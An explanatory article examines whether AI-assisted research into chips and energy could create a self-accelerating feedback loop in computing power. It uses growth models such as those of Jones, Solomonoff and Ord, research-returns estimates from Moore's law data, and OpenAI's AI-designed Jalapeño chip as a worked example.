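# Feedback from AI-driven scientific discovery to computing hardware and energy

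## What is the loop from scientific discovery to computing power?

AI systems now help with research in physics, materials science, biology and mathematics. Some of that research concerns what AI runs on, including computer chips, the factories that make them, and electricity. If it yields better chips, a new kind of computer or more usable energy, AI developers can get more computing power for the same money or electricity, which generally lets them build more capable AI. That AI can then take on more of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such an arrangement a feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow. They add that most technologies arguably have such a loop, so the interesting question is how much of an improvement feeds back into the system.

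The argument began with the mathematician Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual work. Since designing machines is part of that work, he reasoned, the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His wording covers both programs and chips, which behave very differently.

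### How to count computing power

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running AI, measured in arithmetic operations. Training is the long and expensive process that produces an AI model, and inference is running the model to answer questions or do work. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a training method that needs half the operations for the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Growth in compute is so large that people in the field count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

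MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the price-performance of new graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers use, grows about 1.35 times a year. They also estimate that the calculation needed to train a model to a given level falls to about a third each year. If a developer's budget buys 100 units of calculation for a training run today, the same budget will buy 135 units in a year, and better software will make those worth 405 of today's units. The calculation used in actual training runs has grown faster, by about 4.5 times a year before any gain in software, mostly because developers spend more. With the software gain, the 100 units become the equivalent of 1,350, an increase of a little over one order of magnitude.

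Better chips account for a small part of this growth, roughly a ninth when counted in doublings. A discovery that doubled price-performance overnight would equal more than two years of ordinary progress in chips, but only about three months of the total growth. A loop that works by improving chips therefore starts from one of the slower components of AI progress, and would have to speed it up a good deal before anyone noticed the difference in AI. These growth rates are estimates from early 2025, and the one for training runs mixes official figures with informal guesses.

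### The links, followed through one chip

A research result must go through several steps before it leads to a more capable AI. Someone has to turn the finding into a working device, a factory has to be able to make the device in quantity, and data centre operators have to buy it, install it and supply it with power. The loop is complete only if the installed capacity is then used to produce AI that is better than its predecessor, and in particular better at research.

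The Jalapeño chip illustrates most of this path. OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled it in June 2026 as a processor for inference. OpenAI used its models during the design to search for more compact arithmetic circuits. According to Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, a German trade-press account of the work, one redesigned multiplier needed about 15% less area for its logic cells and took one clock cycle instead of two. Cell area fell by 13% and 10% in two whole computing units, and the improvements were confirmed in the manufactured chip. Hardwareluxx notes that these savings apply to individual blocks of logic and that the chip as a whole did not shrink by as much.

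The finding became a device, and by June engineering samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. OpenAI says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a finished chip design is sent for manufacture, and credits its own models with part of that speed. The company was still qualifying the chip for production in August 2026, when it published *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected a limited number of systems that year and more the next.

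The next step, from installed capacity to more capable AI, is indirect. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training, so the chip cannot directly produce a better model. If it takes over the work of answering users, though, it could free other chips for training or let the same electricity run more AI research assistants. OpenAI describes the loop differently, as a flywheel in which efficient infrastructure leads to better models, better models bring in customers and revenue, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure.

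That loop runs through money. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that it is already running, since the leading AI companies increase their compute by three to four times a year and their revenue by four to five times. A company that sells more can buy more chips whether or not its AI contributes anything to science, so growth in the number of chips is poor evidence for a loop through research. Better evidence would be an improvement in chips that is traceable to AI, followed by AI that is better at finding the next improvement.

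### Why one weak link is enough

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple rule for the strength of such a chain. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the elasticities along it:

strength of loop = ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

Suppose that four links pass on a 1% improvement in full and a fifth passes on only a tenth of it. The loop then returns 0.1%, and if any link passes on nothing, it returns nothing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to a similar model, in which only part of a potential gain may survive the development pipeline and that part returns later as research productivity.

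The links also fail for unrelated reasons, so it is risky to judge one by how well another is doing. Researchers may be unable to make a material that looks excellent in a simulation, or a factory may have no way of working with it. A good product may have to wait for a grid connection. Even with the chips installed and running, a shortage of high-quality data could hold back the next model. Cunningham and colleagues list this possibility among their bottlenecks, which are inputs that limit the result however much the others grow.

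A device can also work exactly as intended and yield little, because it speeds up the wrong part of the job. When a language model writes out its answer piece by piece, as OpenAI explains, the chip's speed depends more on how fast it can fetch data from memory than on how fast it can calculate. Cunningham and colleagues write the general case for two necessary processes whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

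where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and A is the efficiency of the whole. If calculation and data movement each take half the time, then infinitely fast calculation would double the overall speed and could never do more. A brilliant circuit has the same ceiling as a merely good one.

### Three loops, and the electricity to run them

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and anything else that can be improved without changing the stock of chips. In the chip technology loop, AI makes each chip better. The central example is AI taking over all the intellectual work in the research departments of Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the most advanced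 chipmaking machines. In the chip production loop, AI and robots produce more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to building the factories. Forethought very roughly estimates that, before reaching physical limits, effective compute could grow by 12 orders of magnitude through software, 6 through chip technology and 5 through chip production.

This scheme has no separate category for scientific discovery. A new semiconductor material counts as chip technology, while a mathematical shortcut that saves operations counts as software, even though it lets the same chips do more. Forethought concedes that the division is "somewhat arbitrary" and that basic materials science, which sometimes takes very long to reach the chip industry, could be its own category. It also judges that chip design and ASML's research drive progress more than basic materials science does. This is an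 impression without measurements behind it, but if it is right, basic materials science is the most scientific part of the loop and also among the slowest and least important.

Most discussion of self-improving AI is about the software loop, which can run inside a single company. A better training method is information, so the company can use it on every chip it already owns as soon as it trains the next model. A better chip helps only the machines that contain it, and someone has to manufacture those first. Forethought also expects AI to take over chip research later than software research because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in firms that do not build AI, the tasks are more varied, and the experiments must be physical.

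Software and hardware research also require different kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and show that the software loop can close with narrow capabilities alone. Hardware research probably needs more of the broad ones, because it involves laboratories, suppliers and production lines. Circuit optimisation is a partial exception, since design software can check whether a proposed circuit still works and how much area it takes, which may be why it has produced the clearest results so far.

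Software and hardware gains multiply each other, however, because effective compute is the product of the two. Better hardware may also ease a shortage of compute for software research. Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI researchers became plentiful, chips for their experiments could become the scarce input.

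Chips need electricity, and Forethought brings energy in mainly as the ceiling on chip production. It deserves a separate place in the chain, because a data centre can run short of power long before anyone runs short of chips. The number of operations per second that it can sustain is the smaller of two quantities:

C = min(N × s, P × e)

N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip, P is the available power in watts, and e is the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Once power is the limit, adding more chips does not increase C. Research can then increase C by raising P, through more usable energy, or e, through more efficient chips.

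Jalapeño is an attempt at the latter. In OpenAI's tests, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the comparison systems. On one open model, it reached 85,448 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per second per kilowatt, compared with 44,960 for an Nvidia system. With a fixed power supply, that gain would be equivalent to having 50 to 90% more electricity. OpenAI ran the tests itself, though on a public benchmark, and counted only the chips' rated power, which excludes cooling and the rest of the data centre.

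### Three strengths of claim

The mildest version of the claim that AI will improve its own hardware is that AI speeds up hardware progress somewhat. In November 2026 OpenAI described applying its models to the design of AMD chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, the models improved circuits of a coming graphics processor by up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA), the three measures chip designers use to compare circuits. OpenAI says this fit a year of design work into less than five months, but the comparison is its own. The 14% is a best case for single blocks, so the whole processor will not be 14% faster. Even taken at face value, OpenAI's account only concerns how fast hardware improves.

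A mild speed-up in research does feed back into further progress, but that alone means little. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including Xerox employees working on the next photocopier, but this feedback loop died out almost immediately.

A much bolder claim is that AI will produce a breakthrough people would otherwise have reached decades later. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods, at their current rate, would have needed 80 years to match AlphaFold's output in one year. This estimate compares only the volume of output, and it assumes that laboratory methods would not have improved and that nobody would have written a similar program a few years later. They also note that experiments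 reveal things about a protein that AlphaFold's predictions leave out. A similar claim about computing would require good reason to think that engineers were nowhere near the result. OpenAI itself estimates that the AMD work is worth about a year.

The boldest claim is that acceleration will be self-sustaining, meaning that progress will keep speeding up without growth in human labour or other outside inputs. A single breakthrough, however large, cannot establish this, because it may raise the level of computing power without changing the pace of progress afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a loop could fade even if AI did all the research. The first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, which improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, and the gains keep shrinking. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow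 once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some input to the work cannot keep up.

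## When would the loop speed itself up?

One of the earliest mathematical versions of Good's argument was about hardware. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) interpreted Moore's law, the long exponential fall in the cost of computing, to mean that the amount of calculation a dollar buys doubles about every four years. He assumed that the pace depends on the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial scientists, which would shorten the next doubling further.

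*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) simplifies this to a case in which AI does all the work behind Moore's law. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year, and so on. The total stays below four years however many doublings there are, so the model reaches infinite speed, a mathematical singularity, at the end of the fourth year.

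Solomonoff's own version includes a budget:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, as a multiple of the human community. x is computing power per dollar, R is the rate of spending on AI computers, and the constant k is set so that x doubles every four years while c is 1. If R is 1, the spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at constant prices, and c reaches infinity after roughly four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes it take less than five times as long, because the loop itself supplies most of the growth.

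Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid somewhere before that point. He thought the critical assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The model therefore included scientific discovery from the start, but simply assumed that new discoveries would keep coming.

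The roboticist Hans Moravec studied a similar model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed V, then dV/dt = V² in suitable units, and V becomes infinite in finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) replaced the exponent 2 with (n+1)/n, which is barely above 1 when n is large. V still becomes infinite at time n, so bringing the exponent closer to 1 only delays the infinity.

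Ord retells Moravec's refinement in terms of chip generations. Suppose the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, which in the long run is much slower progress than doubling each time. If faster chips shorten the work in proportion, the generations' durations are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, as multiples of the first. Infinitely many generations then take about 1.6 times as long as the first, so there is still a singularity. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the durations are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. The threshold for a singularity is just above this linear growth.

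*Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999) quotes the programmer Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. Finney expected diminishing returns, as well as "friction" in coordinating ever more computers and people.

### The condition for acceleration

Both of Finney's complaints have a symbol in the equation that most later work uses. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 as a description of technological progress in general:

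dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, which for chips can be price-performance, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A keeps falling. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially because the population that produces it has grown too.

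Now let AI do all the research. If an AI researcher needs a fixed number of operations per second, the number of AI researchers is proportional to operations per dollar, A, times spending on chips, C. In suitable units L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If C is constant, everything now depends on the last exponent. The growth rate rises along with A when λ is greater than β, or in other words when

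r = λ/β > 1

This ratio is the research returns, the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (In Jones's equation, A grows r times as fast as research effort when that effort grows at a steady rate.) A developer with a fixed budget needs one doubling of price-performance to double its AI workforce. If doubling cumulative effort yields more than one doubling of price-performance, the loop produces more labour than it used.

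Ord also uses the symbol r, but for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. Both versions of r exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. But their values can differ, and an r of 1.4 in Ord's sense may be an r of 3 in the sense of research returns.

In this equation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes about 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes two years. The exponents are round numbers for illustration, and only historical data can show the values for real chips.

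| λ | β | Research returns (r = λ/β) | Ord's exponent (1+λ−β) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unlimited | 2 | 0.50 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 2, 2.5, 3.0, 3.7 |

The case without friction reproduces the doubling times of 2, 1 and half a year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, doubling times still shrink fast enough for the whole infinite series to fit into a little over eight years. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6, they get longer, and the tenth doubling takes 13 years. AI does all the research in this case too, so full automation alone does not guarantee acceleration.

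A loop with r below 1 can still be useful. Suppose r is 0.5 and the developer increases spending on chips by a steady percentage each year. The price-performance of chips eventually grows by the same percentage each year, twice as fast as it would if the same spending growth went into a research workforce that did not benefit from better chips. This is not self-sustaining acceleration, because progress slows when spending levels off.

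The increase from outside can also be very large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology across the whole economy, which makes r only about 0.3. With rapid growth in AI research effort, its calculation still gives a fiftyfold rise in the technology level within a decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. Whether r is above 1 may therefore matter little to whether AI could transform technology, but it determines whether the loop can keep speeding up on its own.

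### Each pass around the loop takes time

Jones's equation is continuous, so an improvement in chips adds to the research workforce at once. Real chips have to be manufactured first. If this delay means that every doubling of price-performance takes at least one year, the first three doublings in the accelerating case with r = 3 still take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 years. The fourth takes one year instead of about 0.9, and every later doubling also takes one year.

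From then on, the chips' price-performance doubles each year, which is exponential growth. After ten years it has doubled eight times, compared with five at the original pace. But the acceleration ended during the fifth year, even though λ, β and r stayed the same.

Ord generalises this point with the generation time, the time that one full pass around a feedback loop takes. He treats the loop as a series of separate steps. On the nth pass, which takes the time Tₙ, the technology improves by the amount ΔAₙ. His Singularity Theorem states that A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

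T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many passes fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the times add up to a finite total, infinitely many passes fit, and the loop reaches a singularity as long as the gains add up to infinity. Easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord gives the example of a loop in which A grows by a factor of 2^A on every pass, while the nth generation takes 1/n of the first one's time. Despite its extremely fast growth per pass, this loop never reaches a singularity. A loop that adds only 1/n on the nth pass does reach one if its generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

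Generation time is how long each pass takes, while doubling time also depends on how much each pass improves performance. A pass that takes two years and quadruples performance has a doubling time of one year. The example above set a one-year minimum for doublings, whereas Ord's argument is about a minimum for passes, so its implications depend on the gain per pass. If each generation of chips improves by the same factor, growth ends up exponential, and if each adds the same absolute gain, growth ends up linear. If each generation improves by a larger factor than the last, growth can stay faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

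Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely, and the equal-factor case quite plausible. He expects an explosion to begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate while automation shortens the generations, continue as a faster exponential, and level off when the technology approaches some ceiling. How long the middle stages last depends on the loop. Rewriting the software around an AI model may take seconds and developing better training methods may take months, but Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades. He doubts that the very short loops can achieve much without the long ones, because each short loop covers only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research.

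The theorem rules out an actual infinity, which Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects. Its practical use is to show which number to watch. A measured r above 1 is evidence that growth will accelerate for a while, but how far it accelerates depends on how much further the generation time can shrink. Even without lasting acceleration, research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress each year.

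### When discoveries in one field help another

Jones's equation describes a single technology, but the chip industry uses ideas from many fields and supplies computers to most of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models such an economy as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Higher output also pays for more research, so there is an economic feedback as well as a technological one. Growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns.

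A small extension of Jones's equation shows how a network can accelerate when none of its members could. Suppose that the number of AI researchers depends on spending, on the price-performance of chips (H) and on the efficiency of software (S), so that L = C × H × S. Fixed shares of these researchers work on chips and on software. At constant spending, growth accelerates if

r_H + r_S > 1

where r_H and r_S are the research returns in the two fields. If both are 0.6, each field would slow down alone. Together they speed up, because any gain in one also enlarges the workforce of the other. A value of r below 1 for chips therefore does not rule out a contribution by chips to a joint acceleration.

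Higher spending on chips can lower the threshold in a similar way. If a developer spends 0.5% more on chips whenever price-performance rises by 1%, the workforce grows by 1.5%. A single technology then needs an r above two thirds instead of 1.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years when they assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors. Although 5% is modest, full automation of software research is a large assumption. The six years start only once that happens, which may be late or never. The simulation also does not show that 5% automation would set off an explosion in hardware research alone.

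Ord's point about time also applies here, since the model belongs to the family of growth models he criticises for treating feedback as continuous. If chip generations have a minimum length, the singularity is better read as a date by which the model no longer describes the industry. Growth may well be very fast for a period before then.

### Work that more AI researchers cannot replace

According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines what "fast enough" would mean in AI research. Its model divides research into many tasks, all necessary to some degree, and AI can do only some of them. At the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, AI that can do half the tasks raises a research team's output at most about sixfold, however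 many copies are running. At 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold. Output is limited because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

Progress must therefore both make AI capable of more tasks and get more AI labour from the same chips. If AI only becomes more capable, a fixed amount of compute must be spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate research return for each, 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for the loop to speed itself up. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. These figures concern the software loop and hold the stock of chips constant, but they suggest that better chips would help with the supply of labour, where Tadepalli's estimate is closest to falling below 1, because more operations per dollar mean more AI labour.

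*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones, gives a similar framework for research in general. In it, how far AI can speed up a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Fields from cancer drugs to software design may differ on all three, so a figure for AI research is a poor guide to the speedup in a chip factory.

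Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for their experiments. The longest-running dispute about the software loop is whether careful thinking can replace experiments if AI provides a nearly unlimited number of researchers but the chips for experiments stay the same. Economists describe the answer with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and when it is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit. Suppose compute and labour matter equally to a team, and its labour grows a hundredfold while its compute stays the same. Its effective research effort rises thirtyfold if σ = 2 but less than doubles if σ = 0.5, and in the second case even a millionfold increase in labour would add hardly anything more.

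Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β for growth to explode, which is the familiar condition. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing, and growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

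Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the ratio of compute to staff shows how the companies responded. In the simplest model, the estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. In a second model, researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest AI systems. Those systems grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

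The same data thus support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an experiment. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the research compute figures are guesses, since Whitfill and Wu apply a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year. AI researchers also disagree about compute, which came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, others as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

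The hardware loop avoids part of this problem. Better chips lower the cost of both experiments and AI researchers, so compute and AI labour can grow together, and it matters less whether one can replace the other. This helps less if only experiments at the frontier are useful and developers use the cheaper chips to build larger systems, because each experiment then needs more compute.

Research on the chips themselves is often limited by physical experiments rather than computation. Developing a new process step requires test wafers and time on expensive machines, and cheaper computation provides neither. Speeding up this research therefore depends on whether AI labour can replace physical experiments, for example through better simulations, which data on AI companies cannot show.

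### How many researchers can work at once

If λ is constant, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are, so with enough of them a technology could advance as fast as anyone likes. Trammell (2026) rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds, and each round could start only after the previous one had finished.

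According to Trammell, two things limit parallel work in AI research. First, experiments contain steps that depend on earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any single one. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The effective amount of research is then the smaller of the labour available and the labour that this technology can put to use.

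If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, r > 1 remains the condition for explosive growth. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology under study, growth explodes later and more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an r below 1 on fixed inputs still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

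*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a milder version of the problem, in which the AI workforce takes on the easily divided tasks first, so λ declines as the workforce grows. In the accelerating case from the table, λ starts at 0.6 and β is 0.2. Acceleration would end once λ fell to 0.2, even if ideas were no harder to find than the equation already assumes.

In an afterthought to his article, Solomonoff argued the opposite, that a machine with n times the capacity should be much more than n times as productive, because its parts can share everything they know, while human scientists can share only what they can put into words. Trammell partly agrees. AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and exchange code and results without years of training, which could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. Individual AI researchers may also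 become more intelligent, which helps without adding to their number. But copies of one model tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

There is hardly any evidence on how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. An equivalent test for chip manufacturing would be slower and far more expensive, because many of the agents' ideas would have to be tested on a real production line.

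## What has research effort bought in chip performance so far?

Moore's law provides the best evidence on the returns to chip research, because there are decades of data on both the chips and the research behind them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used it as a leading example of research that becomes less productive over time. The paper found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

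In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. They divided it by the average earnings of highly educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers", the number the money could have hired. The spending includes laboratory equipment and materials. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8% a year. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady 35% a year. (These rates are continuously compounded, so 35% a year multiplies the count by about 1.4 each year.) If 18 times the research effort produces the same percentage growth, each researcher contributes an eighteenth as much.

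The 18-fold figure depends on which spending counts as chip research. When Bloom and colleagues included only the part of each firm's budget that matched its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose eightfold. For Intel alone it rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth is a poor guide to the industry's. Bloom and colleagues also assumed the 35% growth rate for the whole period instead of measuring it year by year. Any slowdown in Moore's law would mean research productivity fell even faster.

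### Why the same data look good for the loop

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times and transistor density about 21 times. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the research returns:

r = 35% / 6.8% ≈ 5

Ideas got harder to find, but r was still far above 1. The 18-fold increase in research effort was expensive because companies had to find and pay the researchers. If AI did the research, 21 doublings of price-performance would supply 21 doublings of the AI workforce, but only four were needed to keep up the pace. Even the least favourable of Bloom and colleagues' measures, which counts only Intel and AMD, gives an r of about 2.6.

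Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.2 for chips. It is 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Among all their estimates, only one measure of cotton yields has a lower value than chips. Research productivity nevertheless fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, because research effort on chips grew so quickly. They suggest that this effort was worthwhile because so many industries use chips.

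These data determine r but not λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. If the true λ is 0.5, the same data imply a β of 0.1 and r is still 5, but the loop would accelerate more slowly. With full automation and constant spending, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, compared with 57% if λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues also note that λ may be lower in the short run, since a sudden expansion of research causes more duplicated work than a gradual one. Chip research has only ever expanded gradually, but AI might expand it suddenly.

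AI developers care about price-performance more than transistor density. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development, therefore repeats the division with price-performance. It uses cumulative research, meaning total inflation-adjusted spending up to a given year.

| Period | Yearly growth of price-performance | Yearly growth of cumulative research | Research returns (r) |
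|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson takes 5.2 as his central estimate. This agrees with the figure for transistor density, but the two are not fully independent, because he took the research spending data from Bloom and colleagues and extended it beyond 2015. The returns to research also fell noticeably after 2008.

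Cumulative research responds slowly to a change in budgets because each year's work adds little to the total. If the total is growing by 5.4% a year, doubling the yearly amount of research would still take about nine years to double the total, while raising it tenfold would take less than two. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers a milder change, in which yearly research spending starts to grow by 17% a year instead of about 5%. With an r of 5.2, price-performance would eventually double about every nine months, but only after more than a decade.

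Dividing the growth rates gives chip research all the credit for better chips. Some of the credit belongs to the growing market, which let manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over more chips. Chip research also draws on ideas from other fields, such as the discoveries in unrelated branches of materials science that Bloom and colleagues mention. This outside help makes chip research look more productive than it is, so it does not undermine their conclusion that productivity fell. But r may be too high as a result. If AI took over the research at chip companies while the rest of science continued at its usual pace, ideas from other fields would not come any faster.

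Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes. This feedback loop ran throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, yet growth stayed roughly constant while research effort rose 18-fold. Better design tools were evidently not enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration while people still did most of the thinking.

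### From all research to AI research

An r of 5 applies when every research input doubles, including laboratories, test wafers and machines, but AI would at first supply only the thinking. Forethought therefore adjusts r in three steps. It assigns human thought a 60% share of chip research, which lowers r from 5 to 3. It then raises r to 6 because better chips also make each AI researcher more capable, and lowers it to 4 because it expects returns to decline.

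The first adjustment is to multiply r by thought's share. If that share is 60%, doubling thought while everything else stays the same raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. This is 60% of a doubling, so it yields three doublings of price-performance instead of five. At a share of 40%, r would be 2, and at 20% it would be exactly 1, where growth no longer accelerates.

A larger problem is that the multiplication keeps thought's share at 60% however much thinking AI provides, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thought and physical inputs. A share that is accurate for today's mix of engineers and machines may be badly wrong once thinking is a thousand times more plentiful. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited thought would raise research effort only 2.5-fold with today's laboratories and machines. AI would then give chip research a useful one-time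 boost, and r for thought alone would fall towards zero as the boost ran out.

The step from 3 to 6 comes from counting a second benefit of better chips. A developer can use them to run more copies of an AI researcher and also to train a more capable one. If each benefit is worth a doubling of research labour whenever price-performance doubles, the labour supply grows with A² instead of A, and the r that matters for the loop is twice as high. Counting the second benefit is reasonable, since more capable researchers might also learn more from each test wafer. But its size can't be estimated from the history of chips, because human engineers did not become twice as productive with every doubling of chip performance. It also comes later than the first benefit, since someone has to train a new model on the new chips.

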